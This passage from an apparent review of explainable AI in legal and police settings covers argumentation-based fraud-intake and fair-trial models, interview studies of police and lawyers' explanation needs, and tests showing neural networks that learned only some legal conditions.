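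Predictions made by arguing from past cases can be less accurate than those made by other methods. In tests on four datasets, the game classified 77% of the telephone customers correctly, against 73% for an ordinary decision tree. On a database of terrorist incidents, where the task was to identify suicide attacks, the game got 95% right, but so would a program that always answered "no". On a measure that corrects for this, where guesswork scores 0 and perfection 1, the game scored 0.38 and the decision tree 0.80. Peters and colleagues describe a similar result from real legal data. In a study by Nouwens and others of more than 30,000 Dutch decisions about medical fitness to drive, conventional measures of similarity predicted outcomes more accurately than precedential constraint alone.

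The COMPAS results are the most discouraging for criminal justice, because the game could justify both outcomes for 86% of the people in the test. An official could have received a well-formed argument from precedent that a person would reoffend and another that the same person would not. For the other 14%, the game could justify only one outcome, and it was right 75% of the time, compared with 71% for a random forest (a standard method that combines many decision trees) on the same people. That difference disappeared on a separate set of test cases. Still, a program that reports that the precedents support both outcomes gives its reader a reason for caution, as the original method did when precedents forced both outcomes.

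Peters and colleagues also argue that their explanations are simpler than decision trees, because the argument for a COMPAS case has 72 branches on average and the decision tree has 1,993 end points. This comparison is too favourable to their method, because a reader can follow one decision through the tree along a single path, about 15 tests long on average, while the argument must include a reply to every attack. For the telephone customers, the argument was short, with two or three branches compared with a path of 11 tests. Peters and colleagues say that it remains unclear which form domain experts find more intuitive, and that finding out will require a systematic user study.

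## Formal theory: explaining a decision by rules and exceptions

Arguing from precedent suits areas of law in which judges weigh one factor against another. Where a statute sets out conditions and exceptions, developers can write these as rules for a program to apply. An explanation can then follow the program's steps. The Dutch police use such a system to advise people who want to report online fraud, and researchers in Liverpool built another to assess whether a trial was fair.

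### The Dutch fraud intake tool

The Dutch police receive more than 40,000 reports of alleged online trade fraud a year. Some turn out to concern something else, such as a seller who sent the wrong product. The intake tool questions people as they prepare a report and advises them either to file it or to take another step, such as contacting a legal help desk. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud*, last changed in November 2025, lists the tool as "in use", with a start date of September 2019 and a blank field for an impact assessment. People can ignore the advice, and the police process every report whatever the tool recommended.

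Under Article 326 of the Dutch Criminal Code, a seller commits fraud only if they intend to benefit unlawfully and use a false name, tricks or a web of lies to make someone hand over money or something else of value. A parcel that never arrives is therefore not enough. The tool's developers turned this article and police policy into rules with exceptions.

Bex (2023), in *The National Police Lab AI*, illustrates the process with an invented report. A buyer saw a bicycle for sale on eBay. The seller said he lived far away and would send it, so the buyer paid, but nothing came. The buyer then saw on Facebook that the seller lived nearby. Software that analyses text extracts three observations from this story: the buyer paid, the bicycle did not arrive, and the seller gave a false location. In simplified form, the rules are:

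1. If the product did not arrive, the seller did not send it, unless the buyer has waited less than five days or the delivery failed.
2. If the seller gave a false location or used a false website, the seller deceived the buyer.
3. If the buyer paid, the seller did not send the product and the seller deceived the buyer, the case is presumably fraud.

The three observations are enough to build an argument for fraud, but either exception would defeat it. The tool therefore has to ask how long the buyer waited and whether the delivery failed.

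In *Estimating Stability for Efficient Argument-based Inquiry*, Odekerken, Borg and Bex (2020) work out when such a tool can stop asking questions. They give every claim one of four statuses.

| Status of a claim | Meaning | Example, for the claim "presumably fraud" |
|---|---|---|
| Defended | The program accepts an argument for it | The buyer waited long enough and the delivery did not fail |
| Out | Arguments for it exist, but an accepted argument attacks each one | The buyer did not wait long enough |
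| Blocked | Arguments for it exist and the program accepts none, but no accepted argument attacks all of them | A second rule, equally strong, clears any seller on a list of trusted shops |
| Unsatisfiable | No argument for it exists | The buyer never paid |

Let *K* be the facts known so far and *Q* the set of all answers that the tool could obtain. A possible future is any set of facts *K*′ that does not contradict itself and for which

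*K* ⊆ *K*′ ⊆ *Q*.

A claim is stable if no further information could change its status. Once the claim of fraud is stable, further questions are pointless. Until then, a question is relevant only if an answer could help change the status.

Three questions are open in the bicycle case: whether the buyer waited, whether the delivery failed and whether the seller used a false website. Each can be answered yes, answered no or left unanswered, which gives 3³ = 27 possible futures. The claim of fraud is defended in 12 of them and out in the other 15, so it is not yet stable. The question about the website is irrelevant because the false location already establishes deception.

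Suppose the tool asks about waiting, and the buyer replies that only three days have passed. Nine possible futures remain, and the claim of fraud is out in all of them, so the tool can stop without asking about the delivery. If the buyer had waited long enough, the tool would also have had to ask about the delivery, and a "no" would have made the claim of fraud stable and defended.

In Bex's example, the buyer receives a reply saying that this is not a case of fraud because they did not wait at least five days, and recommending that they not file a report yet. This matches the rules, but "not fraud" is too strong when the rules only support "too early to tell". Once the five days have passed, the same facts will make the case presumably fraud. Article 326 contains no waiting period, so the five days probably come from police policy, which is not mentioned in the reply. The wording matters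 because, as Bex reports, people follow this advice more often when it comes with an explanation.

Checking every possible future soon becomes impractical, since 20 open questions would produce about 3.5 billion of them. Odekerken and colleagues show that the problem is coNP-hard, which means that a fast method that is always exact probably does not exist. They therefore use an approximation that works through the rules and determines which statuses each claim can still reach. Its running time grows in proportion to

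|*L*|² · |*R*| + |*L*| · |*R*|²,

where |*L*| is the number of statements in the system and |*R*| the number of rules. Whenever the method reports that a claim is stable, this is true. In certain cases with conflicting support or attacks, it can miss that a claim is stable. The tool may therefore ask an unnecessary question, but it will not stop while an answer could still change the result.

The intake tool can skip some questions, as a simple decision tree could. According to the Algorithm Register, it can also explain which legal rules led to a question and why it does not need to ask another.

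### Sufficient, necessary, minimal and contrastive explanations

The buyer might want to know more than which rule applied, for example whether anything else stands in the way of a report. Borg and Bex (2024), in *Minimality, necessity and sufficiency for argumentation and explanation*, define several kinds of explanation that answer different questions. The refused report needs only three arguments to illustrate them:

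- N: unless someone shows otherwise, this is not fraud.
- F: the buyer paid, the bicycle did not arrive and the seller gave a false location, so this is presumably fraud.
- W: the buyer has waited less than five days, so the bicycle may still arrive.

F attacks N, and W attacks F. A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. A set is admissible if its members do not attack each other and it defends all of them. The program can build the grounded extension, introduced in the previous section, step by step. It accepts W because nothing attacks W. Since W attacks F, the program then rejects F and accepts N, which W defends.

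In other cases, two arguments may attack each other, and a person could reasonably accept either. A sceptical reasoner then accepts only arguments that belong to every acceptable set, while a credulous one accepts any argument that belongs to at least one. Borg and Bex cover both attitudes, which give the same result for the bicycle.

A set of arguments is sufficient for N if its members do not attack each other and it defends both itself and N against every attacker. An argument is necessary for N if every admissible set that contains N also contains that argument. {W} is sufficient for N, and W is necessary for it. The two definitions give the same reason here because there is only one obstacle to the report.

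They come apart if the delivery also failed. Call this argument D, and let it attack F as well.

| Kind of explanation | Question it answers | Short wait only | Short wait and failed delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | What is enough to support the refusal? | {W} | {W}, {D} or {W, D} |
| Minimal sufficient | What is enough, with nothing to spare? | {W} | {W} or {D} |
| Necessary | What can the refusal not do without? | W | Nothing |
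| Contrastive | Why "not fraud" rather than "fraud"? | W | W and D |

If the tool gave the buyer only one minimal sufficient explanation, the tool might mention the short wait and leave out the failed delivery. The buyer would then wait, return and be refused again. To overturn the advice, the buyer has to defeat at least one argument in every minimal sufficient set, and so needs to see all the sets. The list of necessary arguments would not help, because it is empty.

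Borg and Bex (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions*, add contrastive explanations, which compare the fact, here "not fraud", with the foil, the alternative that the person asking has in mind. The explanation consists of the reasons for accepting the fact that are also reasons for rejecting the foil. Here W defends N and defeats F, so it belongs in the explanation. An advantage of argumentation is that the program can often find the foil when the question leaves it out. If the buyer asks only "Why is this not fraud?", the program can identify F as the foil from the attacks.

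Once the buyer has waited long enough and the delivery has not failed, nothing attacks F. An explanation that lists the arguments defending F would then be empty, so the system has to name the facts from which F starts. Suppose the seller had also used a false website. Payment and non-arrival would then be sufficient for fraud when combined with either the false location or the false website. Only payment and non-arrival are necessary, because they appear in both combinations. Borg and Bex suggest giving this kind of explanation to citizens, because citizens supplied the facts themselves, while a police analyst may prefer a summary of the arguments.

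The benefit is clearer in the paper's own fraud example, which has nine rules and includes every observation together with its opposite. This produces 35 maximal sets of acceptable arguments, ten with an argument for fraud and 25 with one against. Selecting only minimal explanations still leaves five for fraud and nine against. By contrast, the necessary explanation for fraud contains only the fact that the complainant had paid. The smallest sufficient explanation for "not fraud" is that the complainant had not paid, whereas an ordinary explanation might also mention the delivery and the seller's contact details.

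Shorter explanations are probably easier to read, but the definitions cannot show which kind people understand best. Borg and Bex planned a study with citizens and police analysts to find out.

### A web-shop checker that an analyst can correct

Dutch police analysts also investigate web shops that may be fraudulent. *Towards Transparent Human-in-the-Loop* (Odekerken and Bex, 2020) proposes a design for this task that combines rules with the reasoning from precedent described earlier. Odekerken and Bex chose it over ordinary machine learning partly because fraudsters adapt to a detection system, so an AI expert would have to keep updating a trained model.

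The program first collects features from the shop's website and from outside organisations. It then applies rules that turn these features into factors for or against the shop. For example, if the site displays the logo of a quality mark but the company behind the mark has no record of the shop, the logo is presumably fake. Finally, the program compares these factors with those of earlier shops that analysts labelled fraudulent or trustworthy. If one of these precedents forces the outcome, the new shop gets the same label. Otherwise, the program leaves it undecided.

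An analyst can intervene at each stage. If she looks at the page and sees no logo, she can correct the feature, and the program will withdraw the factor "fake logo" because the rule for an analyst's observation is stronger than the rule for the software's. She can add a factor that the program lacks, which developers can later use to write new rules. She also decides the cases that existing precedents don't settle, so her decisions cannot contradict those precedents, and they become precedents themselves.

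The sample explanation is more useful than most in the previous section. It presents a shop as apparently trustworthy because its Chamber of Commerce number exists and its VAT number is valid, and it names a comparable earlier shop. It adds that the advice would change if payments went to a foreign bank account, which the analyst can check by making a payment. Odekerken and Bex intended such suggestions to stop analysts from relying too much on the program.

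There is little evidence on how well this works. Bex mentions an informal evaluation in which 90% of the classifications of fraudulent shops were accurate. The users found the program useful but thought that work processes would have to change, and one comment was "I have to check the website myself anyway". The evaluation does not show whether the explanations helped anyone catch the remaining errors.

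The police can have fraudulent shops taken offline, while trustworthy ones may go on a white list for the fraud intake. If one of those errors put a fraudulent shop on the list, its victims might be advised not to file a report. They could be given the true explanation that the shop was on the list, but they would have no way of knowing why it was there.

### The Liverpool model of the right to a fair trial

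In *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases*, Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023) modelled Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair trial. They built the model from the European Court of Human Rights' guides to the article rather than training it on past judgments.

The model is an abstract dialectical framework (ADF), which gives each statement its own condition for acceptance. In the frameworks described so far, arguments can only attack each other, and all must pass the same test for acceptance. An ADF consists of a set of statements *S*, a set of links *L* ⊆ *S* × *S*, and for each statement *s* a function *C*ₛ that determines whether to accept *s* from the values of the statements directly below it. Because each statement has its own condition, developers can change one when the law changes without rewriting the others.

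The outcome depends on five issues: whether the applicant is a victim, whether the application is admissible, whether the case was fair and public, whether the court presumed the applicant innocent, and whether the applicant had certain minimum rights of defence. Each issue divides into factors, and these end in 35 yes-or-no questions. One branch looks like this:

| Level | Statement | Condition for acceptance |
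|---|---|---|
| Outcome | There was no violation of Article 6 | All five issues are accepted |
| Issue | The case was fair and public | All six of its factors are accepted, including legal certainty |
| Factor | The courts upheld legal certainty | The highest court's findings are binding, or there was a good reason to reopen the case; and no conflict in the case law made the case unfair |
| Lower factor | A conflict in the case law made the case unfair | There are profound and long-standing differences, and nobody has used the available tools to overcome them |
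| Questions | Are there such differences? Has anyone used tools to overcome them? | The user answers yes or no |

Suppose a lawyer answers that the highest court's findings are binding, that profound differences exist and that nobody has tried to overcome them. Under the model's rules, these answers mean that there was an unfair conflict, so legal certainty fails. The case was therefore not fair and public, and the result is a violation. If the lawyer changes only the last answer, legal certainty holds. A reader who disagrees with the result can trace it to that answer.

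The program explains its decision by printing a sentence for every statement, which takes more than 40 lines for a typical case. The Liverpool team shortened the explanation for a related tool that checks whether an application is admissible. That explanation starts from the answer that made the application inadmissible, adds the other answers under the same factor, and follows the links up to the outcome. Lawyers who tried this tool were mostly positive, but they did not test the Article 6 model.

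People also write the sentences that the program prints, and these can be wrong even when the logic is right. In the sample output, the program prints that the applicant suffered no disadvantage and that the application is therefore admissible, but in the model the same factor has the label "The victim suffered a disadvantage".

### What 97% accuracy means here

Collenette and colleagues tested the model on 40 decided cases and report 97% accuracy, with one error. Ten of the cases came from an earlier test and 30 were new. The Court had found a violation in half of the new ones. One case, *Khanustaranov v. Russia*, is in both sets, so the test covers 39 different cases. Even if these were a random sample, one error in 39 would be compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 87%.

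The more important limit is that the researchers read each judgment and entered the answers by hand. Some questions, such as "Was there equality of arms?" and "Was the victim presumed innocent?", come very close to the legal issue. When the Court finds a violation, it usually says in the judgment which of these requirements the state breached. The test therefore measures whether the model reaches the Court's conclusion once a person has supplied most of the Court's findings, rather than how well a lawyer could predict the result before the judgment.

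The 15 new cases without a violation were especially easy because the model finds no violation unless an answer indicates a defect, and the researchers entered no such answer for any of them. The 15 new cases with a violation were a better test, and the model got 14 of them right.

The only error, in *Karanović v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*, came from one wrong answer about delays. The published question is "Did the government cause any unreasonable delays?", but in the model a yes means that there were none. Collenette and colleagues attribute the error to a mistake in describing the case, which was legally difficult, and do not mention the wording. Whatever the cause, the explanation let them find the wrong answer quickly, which would be much harder with an opaque classifier.

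They compare their result with 84% for a machine-learning system on 80 Article 6 cases. That system had a harder task because it read the case text itself, although courts write the facts in a judgment after reaching their decision and may hint at the outcome. Without such hints, accuracy can fall sharply. JURI Says, which predicts the Court's decisions on new cases, was right only 55.9% of the time over one recent year. The Liverpool model has the advantage that people can inspect its reasoning, but the 97% is not evidence that it would predict new cases better than these systems.

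### Where judgement remains hidden

Both systems can faithfully explain how they applied their rules to the facts, but somebody had to choose those rules and facts, and people can disagree about these choices.

For the study *Creating an argumentation-based system for fraud detection in law enforcement* (2026), Scheffers gave five researchers in AI and law 75 minutes to turn Article 326 into rules. They worked in two groups, and only the second could use a language model. The first group made tricks a separate requirement for fraud, alongside unlawful benefit and the surrender of property. The second treated tricks as one way a benefit could be unlawful. Scheffers considers the first group's structure closer to the article, although neither group interpreted the article entirely correctly.

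The difference affects the bicycle case. Under the first group's rules, the buyer's payment counts as the surrender of property, and payment without delivery is enough to infer that the seller intended to benefit unlawfully. The false location counts as a trick, so the case is fraud. The second group wrote no rule for inferring intention, so somebody would have to answer directly whether the seller intended to benefit unlawfully. Neither group included a waiting period, the sole basis for the refusal in Bex's version. The three systems could therefore give the same buyer different advice on the same facts, each with an accurate explanation.

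The participants also struggled with clues that suggest fraud without proving it, such as an offer that seems too good to be true. They wanted to give such clues weights, but the software allowed only rules and an order of priority between them. ChatGPT helped the second group get started, but the rules it wrote fitted the example cases too closely to work for other cases. The study was small, and its participants were not experts in criminal law and were deliberately given too little time to finish. Police lawyers would probably agree with each other more often, but they would still have to decide how much evidence of intention is enough.

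Outsiders cannot fully check the choices the police made. Borg and Bex note that the real intake tool uses slightly different rules from those in their fraud example, and they used an adjusted version of the web-shop checker partly because the real system cannot be published. A defence lawyer who wanted to challenge a rule would first have to obtain it.

Judgement is also involved when software turns a story into facts. In another of Bex's invented reports, a man wants to buy champagne online, receives nothing and gets no reply to his emails. One version ends with the remark that he has therefore not transferred the money yet, so the correct label is "not paid". Without that remark, the text doesn't show whether he paid, and a program that guessed "paid" could then reason by valid steps towards a finding of fraud. The intake tool reduces this risk by asking people to confirm the facts it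 has extracted, but this cannot correct a mistake that the person shares. The bicycle buyer may have found the Facebook page of someone else with the seller's name, and would sincerely confirm that the seller gave a false location.

The Article 6 model avoids errors in text extraction because a person answers every question. That person must therefore make the hardest judgements, without guidance from the model. For example, the user has to say whether the national courts dealt with the case in a reasonable time, but the model doesn't define what is reasonable. A lawyer for the applicant might answer no and one for the government yes. The model would then find a violation for the first lawyer, but might find none for the second if their other answers were the same. Each lawyer would receive a complete explanation in which the only disputed point appeared as a fact.

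## Interviews and surveys: what police staff and lawyers say they need

The designers of the systems described so far mostly decided for themselves what a good explanation should contain, but other researchers have asked the people who would read one. Police staff mainly want help with the next step of their work. The few lawyers whose answers are available care whether a program's reasons are based on recognised legal sources.

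### What police staff want from an explanation

In interviews with Dutch police employees who use a text classifier, Herrewijnen, Loerakker and colleagues (2024) found that usefulness and usability mattered a great deal in an explanation, while interpretability and understandability mattered less. Their paper, *Requirements and Attitudes towards Explainable AI in Law Enforcement*, also warns that users often misunderstand explanations because these are too technical or abstract.

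The preference makes sense for text. Suppose a classifier labels a message as a possible threat and highlights three words. An officer can use the highlights to find the relevant passage, then read the message and judge it without knowing how the model weighs words. But the highlights would help her just as much if other words had produced the label, so their usefulness to her is not evidence of their fidelity to the model. The finding may not apply to other tools. An analyst cannot check a 0.7 probability that two crimes share an offender just by reading it, so she has more reason to ask how the tool produced it.

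*Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* reports a longer list of needs, from interviews with twelve criminal investigators in three teams at a UK agency. Nowack and colleagues were building a system to help investigators work through large volumes of potentially distressing material. The first half of each interview covered current practice, and the second half covered what the new system should offer. The researchers could not record the interviews, so they drew 827 separate requirements from their notes.

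The investigators wanted a summary report that gives the reasons for an output and enough context to understand them. For one investigator, a report with the tool's findings and a few key elements to go back and review would be enough. Such a report is close to what the Dutch employees valued, because it directs the reader to the material and contains little about the model.

One investigator thought that a confidence score beside the report might increase trust, and also wanted to know when the tool was unsure. Nowack and colleagues suggest a number from 0 to 1, or the set phrases that intelligence analysts use, from "remote chance" to "almost certain". Such a score is only helpful if it is reliable, so about 90 of every 100 outputs scored 0.9 should be correct. If only 70 are, the score will lead investigators to trust the tool more than they should.

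Investigators put accuracy before speed, and one defined accuracy as understanding context the way a person does. This definition does not establish which errors matter most. Another investigator complained that an earlier tool had flagged a lot of irrelevant material (false positives). The researchers, however, trained several models for each category so that the system would not miss anything important. If the system flags whatever any one of these models flags, it will miss less but produce more false positives. A good explanation might help investigators dismiss these quickly, but the paper does not test this.

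The investigators wanted to check the tool's inputs and outputs and to remain free to decide manually. But their main complaint about their current work was its volume, and one hoped the tool would reduce the amount of material to process by hand. These wishes conflict, because the more outputs investigators check, the less time the tool saves. Investigators with a backlog have to choose between them, a choice they don't face in an interview.

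Two investigators said they would gladly spend time giving feedback or explaining their corrections so that the tool could learn. Nowack and colleagues cite an experiment by Honeycutt and others in which people who gave a system feedback trusted it less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it had improved. The investigators could hardly have predicted this effect on themselves. Interviews and surveys also depend on memory because, as Woodhams and colleagues point out, they rely on people's own reports of how they decided past cases. That caveat applies to one investigator's view that no automated tool they had seen was as effective as manual analysis.

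The published list of requirements also has gaps. The researchers discarded requests outside the project's agreed scope, and confidentiality prevented them from publishing what the investigators wanted the tool to do. The paper therefore would not show whether anyone asked for a fundamentally different system.

### Attitudes to AI in general

Most other studies of police opinion cover technology more broadly. Dempsey, Brunet and Dubljević (2023), in *Exploring and Understanding Law Enforcement’s Relationship with Technology*, interviewed 20 officers in North Carolina for about an hour each. They asked about subjects including predictive policing and self-driving vehicles, but did not show the officers a tool. The officers thought AI played a limited role in their work, but expected its use to grow and to improve public safety. They did not think it would necessarily increase trust between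 the police and the community, and they mentioned ethical concerns and possible infringements of civil rights.

Nowack and colleagues contrast these mixed views with the positive attitudes of the Dutch employees. The questions may explain much of the difference, since the Dutch employees were discussing a tool they used and the Americans were discussing how AI might affect their relationship with the public. The American sample was also unusual. The researchers recruited officers through their university's leadership courses for police and through those officers' contacts. More than half supervised other staff, and only five of the 20 were line or patrol officers, who would most often have to act on a prediction.

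Dempsey and colleagues recommend that police AI be explainable. One reason, which Dubljević gives in NC State's *Study Highlights Complicated Relationship Between AI and Law Enforcement* (2023), is that officials who do not understand a tool's limits may value its output more than they should. This is a good argument for telling officers how often a tool fails, but a weaker one for explaining each output, because an explanation of a single case may not cover the tool's limits.

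Theinert, Snaphaan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 522 officers in 20 Flemish police departments before a large field test of area predictions (*Mapping police officers' anticipated experiences and attitudes towards place-based big data policing*). Answers differed slightly with an officer's position, which suggests that a single interview with a commander is a poor guide to what patrol officers expect. The officers had not yet tried the tool, so their expectations may change with experience.

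Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Attitudes Toward AI-powered Robots in Policing*, studied Chinese officers' views of police robots. *Contextual determinants of police attitudes toward AI-assisted policing*, published in the *Journal of Experimental Criminology* in April 2026, is a vignette experiment, in which researchers vary the details of a short invented scenario and compare the answers to learn which details change people's attitudes. That is an advantage over an ordinary survey, but respondents can approve of an invented tool without having to decide whether its advice is right.

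### What lawyers want

Collenette and colleagues built a program for checking whether an application to the European Court of Human Rights is admissible, and asked lawyers to rate it. The program asks one question at a time and recommends against submitting the application if, for example, the applicant is neither a person nor a legal entity.

Three lawyers tried the program in a pilot, and 14 completed a later survey about a web version. All the lawyers worked with the Court.

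| Subject | Pilot with three lawyers | Survey of 14 lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Do the explanations justify the advice? | Two said yes | Most said yes |
| Is the program useful? | All said yes, one with some changes | Almost all said yes |
| Would it save time? | All said yes | Most said yes |
| Does it reflect how they assess admissibility? | Two said wholly or partly, one said only in some aspects | Mostly positive |

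These ratings are encouraging but fairly coarse. Each question had four possible answers, and the researchers counted the top two as positive, so a lawyer who found the program "useful, though some changes are needed" counted the same as one who would use it unchanged.

In the written comments, one lawyer asked for a checklist of one or two pages instead of a series of questions. Another wanted the program to cite the most important cases, or to use the Court's case law to explain more fully why common defects make an application inadmissible. Collenette and colleagues think they could meet the second request fairly easily by linking each condition in the model to the clause or case behind it.

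Such links matter because a program's rules can be out of date. One of this program's questions is whether the applicant applied within six months of learning of the final national decision, but Protocol 15 to the Convention reduced the time limit to four months from February 2022. A lawyer rating explanations for clarity could give full marks to one based on the old limit, because it would be just as easy to read. A reference to the relevant article would let her compare the program's rule with the current text.

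Another limitation is that the lawyers were human rights specialists, while the researchers eventually want the program to help members of the public, assisted by lawyers who do not specialise in human rights. One of its questions is whether there is "an effective remedy on the national level that the applicant has not exhausted". Unlike a specialist, a person who has just lost a case in their own country probably does not know what counts as an effective remedy. The specialists' ratings cannot show whether such a person would answer correctly, or would notice that a wrong answer had led to the wrong advice.

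The lawyer who wanted key cases and the investigator who wanted key elements to review both wanted the explanation to lead to something outside the tool that they could check. The investigator would go back to the material and decide what to do next, while the lawyer would look for an authority to cite to a court. This difference fits the two jobs, but the only published evidence for it on the lawyers' side is a single comment.

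If this finding holds more widely, it matters for the explanations from precedent described earlier. Those explanations cite a system's training examples, which a lawyer can use as authority only if they are real court decisions. The record of a telephone customer who stayed with the company, or an earlier output of the same classifier, might help an engineer or an analyst but would carry no weight in court.

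### Explanations for people outside the police

Some police staff who want explanations for themselves are less sure how much the public should receive. For *Exploring Police Perspectives on Algorithmic Transparency* (2023), Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues interviewed ten people from UK police organisations and six from companies and consultancies. The interviews covered the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a government template in which public bodies describe the algorithms they use. Most interviewees saw benefits, such as greater public confidence and the chance for forces to learn from each other.

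They also had reservations. One police interviewee thought the public was probably already given more information than it needed or could handle. Another worried that 60% accuracy would not sound very good. A commercial interviewee feared that criminals could exploit a full description of a tool that predicts whether a crime is solvable, because the tool relies on very few pieces of evidence, but doubted this would happen with domestic abuse, where emotions run too high for such planning. Suppliers may also refuse to publish code that a competitor could copy.

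An accuracy figure needs context. If 60% of the cases a tool flags are relevant, compared with only 5% of all cases, the tool is doing much better than chance. But four in ten of its flags are still wrong, and a defence lawyer whose client was flagged would want to know that. The interviewees reasonably worry that the figure will be misunderstood, which is a reason to publish it with an explanation rather than leave it out.

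Zilka and colleagues caution that people who volunteered for the interviews may favour transparency more than their coworkers do. They also stress the need to consult the readers of such reports, including the people the tools affect.

### Who asks, and who is left out

In several of these studies, the researchers had built the tool or had close links to the organisation that used it.

| Study | People asked | Experience of the tool | Researchers' position |
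|---|---|---|---|
| Herrewijnen and colleagues | Dutch police employees | Used the classifier | Part of the funding came from the Dutch police |
| Nowack and colleagues | 12 UK investigators | None, as it was still in development | Built the system |
| Dempsey and colleagues | 20 officers in North Carolina | No particular tool | Recruited through their university's police courses |
| Collenette and colleagues | 3 lawyers, then 14 | Tried the program | Built the program |

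Such links, including Herrewijnen's job at the Dutch police, can make it easier to reach investigators and to know which questions make sense. Nowack's team needed security clearance before they could meet the investigators. But an investigator may hesitate to tell the people building a tool that she doesn't want it, especially if her senior manager put her team forward for the interviews. Payment is a smaller concern. The North Carolina officers knew in advance that they would receive a $60 gift card, while the 14 lawyers learned of their £25 only after completing the survey.

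None of these studies set out to include defendants or defence lawyers. Members of the public have had more opportunity to comment. Sheffield Hallam University's *National consultation reveals public support for AI in policing* (2025) reports that more than 60% of 10,114 people surveyed across the UK supported AI in policing. They also wanted strong oversight and accountability. But people who approve of police AI in general may want a quite different kind of explanation once a tool has linked them to a crime.

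In *Legal Reasoning Through Factor-Based Reasoning and Argumentation in the Context of Explainability*, Billi (2025) set out to find how to secure a right of appeal against decisions by AI, but had no access to a diverse group of lawyers and citizens who could evaluate the explanations. Billi nevertheless suggests that the parties to a case may be interested only in the outcome, while judges need the full reasoning. That seems doubtful for anyone considering an appeal, who already knows the outcome and needs the reasons in order to show what is wrong with them.

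## Computer tests of whether explanations are true to the system and to the law

Anyone appealing against a decision based on AI advice needs to know whether the stated reasons match what the system computed, and whether what it computed matches the law. Suppose a program that awards a benefit ignores one of the conditions in the statute. An explanation that also leaves out that condition is faithful to the system and lets the claimant's lawyer see the error, while one that lists every condition states the law correctly but hides the error. Researchers can test both matches by computer, but the match with the law is easier to test because they can invent cases from rules they already know.

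### Networks that learned only part of the law

In 1993, Bench-Capon invented a benefit for pensioners who visit a husband or wife in hospital, to find out whether a neural network could learn its rules from examples. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software. A claimant qualifies only by meeting all six conditions:

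1. The claimant is at least 60 if a woman, or 65 if a man.
2. The claimant paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. The claimant is married to the patient.
4. The claimant is not absent from the UK.
5. The claimant has less than £3,000 in capital.
6. The hospital is less than 50 miles away if the patient is staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

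A program used these rules to generate claims, half of which were eligible. Each claim contained 12 relevant details and 52 irrelevant numbers. After training on 2,400 claims, the networks classified 99% of new claims correctly.

Steging and colleagues then tested whether the networks had learned individual conditions. In one set of claims, the claimant always meets the first five conditions, so only the distance and the type of patient affect the outcome. Another set isolates the age condition in the same way. A network that has not learned the isolated condition cannot do well on that set, even if its overall score is high. The results below are for the simplest network, averaged over 50 runs.

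| Training data | Ordinary claims | Age condition alone | Distance condition alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary claims | 98.97% | 52.14% | 50.05% |
| 2,400 claims, refusals fail one condition only | 96.13% | 86.40% | 85.77% |
| 50,000 ordinary claims | 99.80% | 60.22% | 64.44% |
| 50,000 claims, refusals fail one condition only | 99.64% | 98.51% | 97.17% |

Half the claims in the distance set are eligible, so the first network did no better than chance. On the age set, it scored below the 57.5% that a program would have achieved by refusing every claim.

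The network could still reach 99% on ordinary claims because most refused claims fail several conditions at once, about four on average. When the program generates a claim meant to fail on distance, it fills in the other details at random, which gives the claimant a 19% chance of having paid enough contributions and a 30% chance of having little enough capital. Only about 6% of such claims meet both conditions, so a network can correctly refuse the other 94% without considering distance. Bench-Capon had calculated that four of the six conditions are enough to decide 98.95% of ordinary claims.

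Real claimants, by contrast, will probably fail on one point at most if they have read the rules before applying, so the condition that the network never learned may decide their case.

The remedy was to train the networks on refused claims that each fail exactly one condition. With 2,400 claims, this raised the scores on the isolated conditions to about 86% but lowered the overall score from 99% to 96%. An official who chose between the two networks by overall accuracy would have picked the one that ignored the distance rule. Networks learned both conditions almost perfectly when the other four conditions and the irrelevant numbers were removed, so the two were not too hard to learn. With all six present, the networks could usually decide claims correctly without them.

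The second set of rules comes from Dutch tort law. A person must repair the damage caused by an unlawful act if the act is imputable to them, meaning that it results from their fault or from a cause for which they are answerable by law or common opinion. The outcome depends on ten yes-or-no facts, so there are 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on 500 examples, which covered about a third of these cases, got 98% to 99% of ordinary test cases right.

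On the 128 cases that isolate imputability, they scored between 91% and 94%. That sounds respectable, but the act is imputable in 112 of the 128, so a program that always answered "yes" would score 87.5%. The networks made their errors on the other 16 cases, and these accuracies mean that they got roughly 8 to 12 of them wrong. In each of those, the network would have made someone pay for damage that the law does not attribute to them. (Steging and colleagues also give an error rate of 87.5%, or 14 of the 16, which does not fit their accuracies.)

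Programs that learn explicit rules can have this problem too. *Arguments, rules and cases in law* reviews three decades of work on the invented benefit. One such program reached high accuracy with rules that never mentioned contributions. Another made mistakes until an expert explained why its decisions in six cases were wrong. Its rules were then correct except for a slightly inaccurate distance limit. In this case, people could correct the system by giving reasons, which is what a successful challenge should achieve.

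In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (2023), Steging, Renooij and Verheij later generated 5,000 cases from the Liverpool model of the right to a fair trial. On a scale where 0 is guesswork and 100 is perfect, a network scored 99.5 overall and 93.1 on the issue it had learned least well. Training on cases decided by a single issue raised the lower score to 98.3. This training helped most when there were few examples, which is the usual situation in law. It still helped on the isolated issues when the researchers reversed a third of the facts at random to imitate inconsistent decisions.

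All these tests depend on someone knowing the right rule, but only for the condition under test. If people knew all the rules, they could write them into a program, as the developers of the Dutch intake tool did, and would not need a network. Nobody has a complete set of rules for crime linkage, for example, but a developer could increase the distance between two offences and check that the estimated probability of a common offender does not rise.

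### What importance scores leave out

Explanation methods should reveal when a network ignores part of the law. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI* (2021), Steging, Renooij and Verheij tested whether SHAP and LIME do this by applying them to the benefit networks.

For the worst network, which was trained on 2,400 ordinary claims, SHAP ranked the claimant's sex and the type of patient outside the 20 most important details and gave distance about the same score as the irrelevant numbers. A reader who knew the rules would have seen at once from this that something was missing.

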